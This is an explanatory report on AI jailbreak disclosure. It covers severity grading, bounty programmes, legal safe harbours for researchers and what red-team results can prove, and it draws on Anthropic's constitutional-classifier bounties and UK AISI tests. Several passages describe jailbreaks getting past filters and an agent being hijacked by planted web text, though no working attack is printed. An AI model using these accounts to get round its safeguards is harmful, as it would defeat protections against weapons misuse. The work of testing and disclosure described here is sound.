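Anthropic also promised to monitor its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. If it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, it will immediately start adding temporary protections. It made no comparable promise about less severe jailbreaks.

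### How the severity framework works

Anthropic is developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other organisations. Anthropic published an early draft that grades jailbreaks from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures:

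| Measure | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give attackers the same help | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
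| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The reviewer scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the grading stops. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can't be lower than this, but it can be higher, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical vulnerability in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon.

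Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe because it would have given attackers something new. A jailbreak that did so today would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests of the other models were accurate, Amazon's jailbreak would probably get a very low grade for the same reason.

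Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense, because attackers gain little from help they can easily get elsewhere. But those tools include other companies' models. If several companies' safeguards fail to block the same dangerous help, each company can give its own failure a low score, and none has much reason to be the first to fix it.

The discoverability score also depends partly on what the finder does. A jailbreak scores lower while a trusted finder keeps it secret and higher once it is public, so an NDA can help keep its grade down. This is reasonable for judging how urgently a company needs to respond, but it makes the grade a poor measure of how weak the safeguard was.

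A published framework at least lets outside experts question a company's scoring. The rule against lowering the total gives some protection against a convenient downgrade, but a company could still score the individual measures too low. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so Anthropic's biology bounty still uses its unpublished rubric.

### Improving the companies' own programmes

In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute used the institute's *From bugs to bypasses* to suggest principles for programmes that collect reports of safeguard bypasses, their term for jailbreaks. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the principles drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a competition to attack AI agents.

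The agencies advise a developer to start with mature systems for managing security and disclosure, because otherwise it may mishandle reports. Before opening the programme, it should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds. The programme needs a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. Each report should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through a unique ID and tools for copying and sharing it.

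These steps would make it less likely that a company loses a report or can't reproduce the problem. With a tracking number, Barton-Cooper could at least have asked xAI about a specific case. But the company would still make all four decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists severity grading and the openness of programmes among the questions the agencies left for further research. The agencies also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

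Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals would limit the company's control more. Besides narrower NDAs, they want each company to publish a rubric detailed enough for a biologist or security specialist to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies as highly severe. The rubric need not include the correct answers to dangerous questions. They also want programmes to run all year and accept jailbreaks for many kinds of harm.

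Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with her grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert, but only with approval from its leadership, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics. If a company overruled the expert in nine out of ten appeals, anyone who read the statistics could see a pattern that no single participant could see.

The company would still have the final say on how severe the flaw is and would decide when to fix it. Much would also depend on who chose the expert. A researcher could describe the flaw in general terms once the waiting period ended, but neither she nor the expert could make the company fix it.

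### Getting a report to every affected company

Companies could also pass reports to one another, so the finder wouldn't have to contact each one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these companies to use the agreement regularly to exchange jailbreak data and methods of protection, and to publish how much they use it.

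An agreement between companies to share reports would help researchers who can't warn other companies because of an NDA. But the company that receives the report would still choose what to share, and a company outside the agreement might learn nothing. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. Their survey covered reporting systems, however, so it could easily have missed private exchanges between companies.

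With the open-source tool FLARE-AI, the person who found the flaw decides who receives the report. She first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs her to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. For other flaws, she fills in between six and 30 fields and downloads a report in a standard format that computers can read. The tool suggests organisations that should receive it, and she chooses among them.

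This could save a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. The form also asks for details that many existing forms miss, such as the model's version and whether the finder used it through a website or another company's product. A developer may need these details to reproduce the flaw.

If the researcher chooses CERT/CC, the report enters VINCE, the centre's existing platform for coordinating software disclosures, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Once CERT/CC's experts decide to alert the affected developers, an outside body knows about the flaw and has judged it worth pursuing, so a developer can't suppress the report by ignoring it.

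The developer can still refuse to cooperate, dispute the severity or delay the repair. FLARE-AI also can't release a researcher from an NDA she has signed. A researcher who wants every affected company to know about a biological jailbreak may have to forgo a private bounty and report through FLARE-AI instead. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that wider sharing has risks too, since a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, but recipients still have to protect their copies.

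### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to eventually handle reports of jailbreaks in all the leading companies' models. Their plan builds on earlier proposals. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises a paper whose 34 authors recommended a standard report form and a central body to coordinate disclosure.

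Under the new plan, the clearinghouse would check a researcher's identity and accept her report year-round. It would grade the flaw with a rubric that all the leading developers had helped write, and ask outside specialists to check the model's answers. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that gave the companies reasonable time to fix the flaw. During the embargo, it could also help the companies share data to improve their filters.

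When the embargo ended, the researcher would receive public credit and a bounty funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long each company took to fix them. These figures would put some pressure on slow companies without revealing dangerous prompts.

A clearinghouse could take over most decisions about answering, grading and publishing reports. But people could question its independence if the companies paid for it and helped write its rubric. It would also have to deal with many poor reports, as curl did. If the companies stopped funding it or refused to act on its findings, it could do little to make them cooperate.

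The US government is setting up a separate clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities under the June 2026 executive order. Anthropic has said it will take part and has promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. This gives someone outside the company a chance to assess the danger, but it doesn't give researchers the independent grading or public credit that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

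Neither clearinghouse could repair a company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent one could provide a basis for mandatory repair deadlines, but somebody with legal authority would have to impose them. Until then, each company can decide whether and when to fix a jailbreak.

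## What does a safe harbour protect a researcher from?

A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot to test its safeguards usually breaks the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. The companies wrote these terms to stop misuse but did not clearly state when they would allow honest testing.

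The researcher faces four separate risks:

| Risk | Who can act against her | What the company she tests can promise |
|---|---|---|
| A civil suit | The company | Not to sue |
| Prosecution | Federal or state prosecutors | To treat her work as authorised and not to report her |
| Account suspension | The company | Not to suspend her, or to hear an appeal |
| A claim by a third party | Anyone else whose systems or data the test affected | To confirm that she acted in good faith |

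Neither a legal safe harbour nor a technical one can stop a prosecutor or another firm.

### How breaking the terms can lead to court

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. It allows civil suits as well as prosecutions. An AI company's terms of service set the conditions for using its model, so the company could argue that anyone who breaks them has exceeded her access. Longpre and colleagues warn of such suits but note that the law on attacks against AI models is complicated.

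The Supreme Court made the argument harder to sustain in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate with his valid login, against his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because it read the Act as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

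A researcher who types a jailbreak into her own chat window seems to be in a similar position, at least if all she gets is a harmful answer. Her position is much weaker if the jailbreak shows her other users' conversations. The Court also left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits, so companies can still try to rely on their terms. If a company has already banned her, it can argue that she has no authorisation at all, so opening a new account to finish the work is riskier.

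The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) creates a different problem, because Section 1201 forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. An AI company could argue that its safeguards are such measures because they stand between the user and copyrighted software. It is doubtful that a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a poison controls access to a copyrighted work. But a wilful violation for private financial gain can be a crime, which is a concern for researchers seeking a bounty.

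Security researchers have faced claims under the CFAA, and section 1201 hampered their work so much that they sought an exemption. There is less evidence of similar legal problems in AI research. The nearest example that Longpre and colleagues give is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company, not suing a safety researcher, but the same argument could be made against a graduate student, who could not afford the same lawyers.

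### What the US government has conceded

In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

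This definition fits a test of whether planted text can make an agent leak someone's e-mail, but it is a poor fit for a test of whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women, because that problem may involve no security flaw. HackerOne pressed the department for guidance on AI. The company's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

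Even where the policy clearly applies, it is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, notes that the policy does not bind courts, civil litigants or the states. An AI company could therefore sue a researcher whom the department would not charge.

Researchers have had less success with section 1201. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and in 2023 it received a petition to exempt research into bias in generative AI. The Library of Congress rejected it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201.

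That reasoning suggests section 1201 is a smaller obstacle than researchers feared, but it doesn't give them an exemption to rely on if a company disagrees. It also points to terms of service and account bans as obstacles, and copyright officials can do nothing about those. *Policy Pulse* lists an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness as an active request for the next round, which it dates to October 2027.

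### Losing an account

For AI researchers, account suspensions are a more immediate problem than lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees, and blocks on credit cards and e-mail addresses make it hard to open a new account. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so this is partly his own side of the story. Midjourney warned in its terms at the time that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money,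 "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

An account matters more in AI research than in much software research. Someone looking for a flaw in the program curl can download it and attack her own copy, but most leading AI models run only on their developers' servers. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers favoured Meta's Llama models partly because they could download and test them without risking an account. A researcher who loses access to a company's model can't use it for her other projects either, including those that broke no rules.

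Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that this fear affected what they studied. Some chose milder attacks, or tested text when images would have been more revealing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts came from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research. The accounts therefore can't show how common the fear is, and they leave out anyone the fear deterred from starting.

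### The two promises that researchers asked for

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two public commitments covering research into any behaviour their usage policies forbid, including tests for hate speech or dangerous advice as well as for security holes.

The legal safe harbour has four clauses. The company makes no DMCA claim against a researcher for getting around its technical protections. It considers her work "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. It waives any term of service that would forbid the research, but only for that research. If someone else sues her, it takes steps to make it known that she acted in good faith.

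The clause on authorisation could help a researcher against criminal charges as well as the company's own lawsuits. Much of the CFAA depends on access without authorisation, so a prosecutor would have a weaker case if the computer's owner had publicly authorised it. Software companies already use such wording. For example, GitHub, which hosts software projects, considers research that follows its bounty rules authorised under both Acts, and it promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to law enforcement.

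Under the technical safe harbour, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It must not restrict research because the results could hurt its interests. It offers an access programme with independent review of proposals, hears appeals against suspensions, and restores the accounts of researchers it has wrongly penalised.

In return, the researcher tests only the systems the company has listed, reports flaws promptly and usually keeps the details confidential for 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

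### Telling researchers from attackers

Companies worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing whether the model provides them, and their prompts might look exactly like a researcher's.

Longpre and colleagues reply, drawing on an earlier proposal for social media research, that protection under a legal safe harbour depends only on what a person does, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people would have broken the rules, and the company could sue them as if there were no safe harbour.

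Reviewing a researcher's conduct after the event works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards anyway. It works less well for suspensions, because a company suspends an account to stop harm before it happens. If the company had to leave every self-declared researcher's account open during the review, an attacker could use that time to collect dangerous answers.

The proposal offers two ways around this. With *pre-approval*, universities, non-profits or government bodies decide which researchers get access. Each organisation receives its own API keys, which let the company trace how the model is used, and is responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. With *review after the fact*, the company may suspend an account but must then allow an appeal, ideally heard by an independent reviewer within a fixed time,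 such as 30 days.

Longpre and colleagues also sketch a combination of registering research in advance and reviewing accounts once they are flagged. Suppose a chemist registers a plan to spend March testing a model's answers about explosives, and lists her university, API key and dates. If the company's filters flag her account that month for questions about explosives, staff check her registration, see that the questions match, and leave the account alone. The registration would not help if the filters flagged her for sexual images of celebrities. If staff are still worried about a registered researcher, they can suspend the account and call her supervisor.

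Pre-approval should stop most impostors, but it also favours people with institutional backing. Southen had no laboratory to vouch for him, and neither do many bug hunters. A company could also approve only a few friendly partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. The best compromise is probably to require pre-approval where a single answer could do serious harm, as in biology, and to rely on appeals elsewhere. A person who falsely claims to be testing a chatbot for bias can do little damage in 30 days.

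### Who decides what good faith means

A safe harbour protects a researcher much less if the company alone judges whether the researcher qualifies. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement to their "final and sole discretion". Longpre and colleagues considered removing this kind of clause the most important condition of a legal safe harbour, because a company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to question the researcher's motives.

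They compared the policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024:

| Company | Legal safe harbour | Explained its action against a user | Had an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Partly | Yes |
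| Meta | Security and some privacy research, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but its usage policy allowed stress tests if the tester reported harmful outputs | No | No |

OpenAI added model safety research to its safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal, although it remained unclear exactly which activities were protected. This suggests that OpenAI had no strong objection to the idea.

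Anthropic still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, in both its Responsible Disclosure Policy and the May 2026 rules of its security bounty. It will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its rules. A report also stays under the policy in force when she made it, which gives her some protection if Anthropic later changes the terms.

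The bigger gap is in what research these promises cover. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that complies with its policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of the company's models. In the same policy, the company invites people to e-mail their jailbreaks. Anyone who does so has good reason to think Anthropic wants the report, but no clear promise that it won't sue over the testing. Neither document mentions account suspensions.

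### HackerOne's ready-made promise

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any company with a programme on its platform can adopt. It supplements the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a 2022 text for ordinary security research.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the legal half of the 2024 proposal. The adopting company considers good-faith AI research authorised. It exempts the researcher, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would interfere with her work. It promises not to sue or report her, even if she bypasses technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against her, the company will, if she asks, make it known that she acted in good faith, as far as it has the information.

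The definition of good faith covers tests for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it would include testing the chatbot that gives women worse career advice. That makes it broader than the Justice Department's policy. A researcher may fall outside the definition if she takes sensitive data, copies the system to build a competing product, or withholds her findings until someone pays her.

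The statement mostly omits the technical half of the proposal. A company that has waived its terms has less excuse to suspend a researcher for breaking them, but the statement does not promise an appeal or the return of her account. The protection also applies only to research that she reports while the programme is active.

The statement doesn't specify who judges good faith either. In its separate guidance, HackerOne advises that the company should not decide alone, that both sides should consult recognised best practice if they disagree, and that the company may not withdraw the protection retroactively. These rules are sensible, but they would protect researchers better if they were in the text that companies adopt.

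It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic, General Motors and the US Defense Department as customers, but it doesn't identify any adopters. Adopters can display a badge on their HackerOne page. The AI safe harbour field is empty in the record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty rules, but the record may be incomplete, because the field for the older safe harbour is empty too.

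Adoption of the older Gold Standard Safe Harbor gives a rough idea of how widely companies might adopt the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted it in 171 of the 590 programmes it could see, or 29%. The source is weak, because pwnkit makes an automated tool for finding flaws and has not published its data. Unless large developers adopt the AI version publicly, it will probably spread more slowly, because companies have to choose it, whereas HackerOne now turns the older one on by default for new programmes.

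### A test that reaches another firm's website

The limits of these promises matter most with agents, which act on systems their developers do not own. Suppose an AI company has adopted HackerOne's statement. A researcher uses her own account to test whether planted text can hijack the company's agent. She expects the agent to visit a harmless page, but it opens a stranger's booking on an airline's website and copies the passport number into the chat. The researcher stops at once, deletes the number and reports the flaw to the AI company.

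| Risk | Does she have protection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suit by the AI company | Yes, if it accepts her good faith | It has promised not to sue and has waived its terms |
| Suspension by the AI company | Only partly | It has waived its terms but has not promised an appeal or reinstatement |
| Federal prosecution | Probably, but with no guarantee | The Justice Department's policy covers good-faith security research |
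| State prosecution | Not from these promises | The federal policy does not bind the states |
| Suit by the airline | No | The airline has promised her nothing |

The airline is the serious problem, because the AI company cannot authorise anyone to open the airline's records. HackerOne's statement covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, and notes that it does not bind third parties.

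*Van Buren* does not help her much either, because a stranger's booking is much more clearly off limits than the airline's public timetable would have been. Her best defence is probably that she neither intended nor expected the agent to reach the booking. The AI company could support her by confirming that she was doing good-faith research, but a court would not have to agree.

The researcher might have some protection if the airline ran its own disclosure programme with a safe harbour, but she would have to report to the airline as well, and its rules would have to cover a visit she never planned. No safe harbour would bind the passenger whose passport number the agent copied.

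OpenAI's rules put more of this risk on the researcher. Its safety bounty accepts reports of hijacked agents, but tests involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools and services, must comply with any third party's terms of service. If an outside service forbids automated access, even a careful test could break OpenAI's rule, and the researcher might lose her claim to a reward and face a complaint from the service.

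She could avoid most of these problems by building an imitation of the airline's website and filling it with invented passengers, which would be the responsible way to begin. But an agent may behave differently on a real site with real logins and unexpected pop-ups, and attackers will use real sites. An AI company's promise is not enough to protect research on those sites, because they belong to other companies. AI companies could help by setting up test sites with willing partners whose own safe harbours cover the research.

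### Private promises and statutory defences

A *statutory defence* is a rule in legislation that a defendant can rely on in court. It would apply without the airline's agreement, and the AI company could not withdraw it. A judge or jury would decide whether the researcher met its conditions, so the companies would no longer decide, at least in court, whether the researcher acted in good faith.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime in the UK, and *Policy Pulse* reported in May 2026 that British researchers still had no statutory defence. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Act, proposes that courts consider whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the conduct was proportionate, what the person intended, and whether they were competent to do the work.

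In the airline example, the researcher would have a strong case on intention, and her decision to stop at the first booking would count in her favour. A prosecutor would probably argue that her test was disproportionate because she could have used an imitation website. The outcome would be uncertain, but the argument would at least be about whether she had behaved responsibly.

Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt people who look for security flaws in the public interest, provided that they report them promptly and do no more than necessary. Because the exemption concerns security flaws, research on bias or false answers would be hard to fit into it. A researcher who tests whether an agent can be hijacked would have a better claim to it.

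CyberUp lists Portugal among eight places that have secured legal protection for cybersecurity professionals, along with Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta and the United States. The list somewhat overstates the protection in the United States. *Policy Pulse* reports in the same issue that no reform of the CFAA has progressed, so federal protection still depends mainly on the Justice Department's charging policy, which a future administration could withdraw without congressional approval.

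Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that the US Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protections for security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. Until it does, a researcher who studies a model's behaviour has to rely mainly on the company's promises.

A statutory defence to hacking charges would not replace all of those promises. It could keep a researcher out of prison and, if well drafted, protect her from civil claims. But it would not give her a right to an account, so a developer could accept that her research was legal and still refuse to let her use its model again.

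## What can a bounty or red-team result show about a model's safety?

If a researcher with legal protection and a working account attacks a model for weeks and finds nothing, the company can announce that its model withstood testing. How much this shows about the model's safety depends on who attacked it, how long they had and what the company would have counted as a successful attack.

### What a run of failures can rule out

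One working jailbreak proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attempt does not rule one out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* against treating red-teaming results as an assurance of safety, calling them "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

A long run of failed attacks can still put an upper limit on the success rate, provided the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts will all fail about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and at any higher rate that is even less likely. A tester who sees 3,000 failures and no successes can therefore put a 95% upper limit of about 0.1% on the true rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*, because the limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts.

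| Attempts, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes this would allow in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Even the small rates in this table could matter for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, if a single success could do serious harm.

The larger problem is that attackers learn. They study the model's refusals, drop what fails, build on what partly works and share what they find. Once somebody has a universal jailbreak, the next attempt will probably work, even if earlier attempts had only a 0.1% chance of success. The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and two tests that Anthropic reported in early 2025 show how poorly that assumption fits human attackers.

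### Anthropic's classifier bounty

In the first test, bounty hunters attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it was protected by two filters that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes rules about which content to allow and forbid, uses a language model to turn the rules into examples, and trains the filters on those examples. One filter checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

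Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 of 800 applicants to look for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The group included academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 of them took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000.

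The participants knew the general design of the defence. For most of the programme they could also revise a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

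This is good evidence that the filters made jailbreaking much harder for these participants. It is weaker evidence about a product that anyone could use, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. This version blocked more than 95% of the machine-written jailbreaks they tried, but the bounty hunters had spent their months of effort attacking only the prototype.

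One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the filter had flagged an answer, and they did not count it against the filters. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but anyone judging the whole system should count it, because an attacker gains as much from a programming error as from a weak filter.

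Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter target because they were most concerned about novices, who can't check a model's claims and need help with nearly every step of making a weapon.

A rough calculation, based on a simplified model in their paper, shows the strengths and limits of that reasoning. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting full help with each, he'll get full help with all ten only about 0.6% of the time. But a trained chemist who needs help with only one step has a 60% chance of getting it, so Willison's objection holds for attackers who already know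 most of the answer.

### Five quiet days and a jailbreak

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break a version of the same defence, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same main title as the paper, reports that 339 people took part, held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

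Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

If the chats came at an even pace, participants had held about 214,000 by the end of the fifth day. The rule of three would then have put the upper limit on the success rate at about 14 per million chats. That limit would not have helped predict what happened next, because participants had been learning all week and had a new reason to persist after Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

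Counting people would have been more sensible. None of the 183 active participants in the earlier bounty had succeeded, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the success rate. At that limit, 160 of 10,000 similar people with similar amounts of time might have found a universal jailbreak. In the later test, one of 339 challengers succeeded, a rate of about 0.3%, which is well within the limit. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but the later success should not have been surprising given the number of people in the earlier bounty.

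Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also kept the filters unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to tell the company about a successful attack.

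### Counting hours instead of attempts

Hours of skilled work are a better measure of a defence than the number of attempts. A program can send 100,000 useless variations of one prompt overnight, which makes a test look more thorough than it is. An expert's hours are harder to inflate, and they come closer to showing what a defender wants to know, which is how much effort a successful attack takes.

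A large total of hours can still overstate how thoroughly a model was tested. The bounty's 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant, and the public challenge's 3,700 hours average about 11. One person who works for 100 hours can build on what she learned in the first 90, but ten people who work separately for ten hours each may all stop at the same obstacle.

Later tests suggest that this matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's defence. It counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

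| Defence | Queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages: a cheap filter passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None as detailed as an unguarded model |
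| Production version: the first stage reads signals inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The finders reported that the four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation defence took an average of 27 hours each, and that the one for the single filter took 100 hours. The average participant in the public challenge would have stopped long before 27 hours.

The trend in the table is encouraging, and the production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial. But the flaw counts are small. If the production version were no better than the last-generation defence, 198,000 queries would expose about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and a test of that size would find one or none about 12% of the time. The absence of universal jailbreaks is even weaker evidence, because at the last-generation defence's rate, 198,000 queries would produce no universal jailbreaks about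 a third of the time.

These calculations treat queries as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the production version's favour, Cunningham and colleagues had raised the top reward to $35,000 and given its attackers sample questions with the marking criteria, which should have made flaws easier to find.

The two-stage defence is the best example of why a bounty alone is not enough, because the bounty's result reflected only what its participants could do. After 569,000 queries, none of them had found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

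### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

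The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The figure comes from comparing two systems on one kind of harm. It shows that a company can make its safeguards much stronger, although seven hours is still only one working day for an expert. It does not show that companies in general have strengthened theirs.

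Protection against other kinds of misuse has improved much more slowly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies said that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company that advertises its resistance to biological jailbreaks may therefore have done little about fraud. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

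Newer and more capable models are not automatically safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance). The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and money a company puts into them.

### What deeper access adds

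Bounty hunters often have little more access to a model than ordinary customers do, but government testers can get more. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI writes that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government body that tests models, has also worked with both companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the two bodies had access to the company's systems at various stages of development.

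With this access, a tester can see which layer of a defence stopped an attack and concentrate on that layer. The tester's failure also becomes more informative, because if experts who know how the filters work cannot get past them in a month, an outsider who has to guess will probably find it even harder.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the company's account of the collaboration. According to a summary of that post, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can act on a user's behalf. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. From May 2025, UK AISI also ran weekly tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

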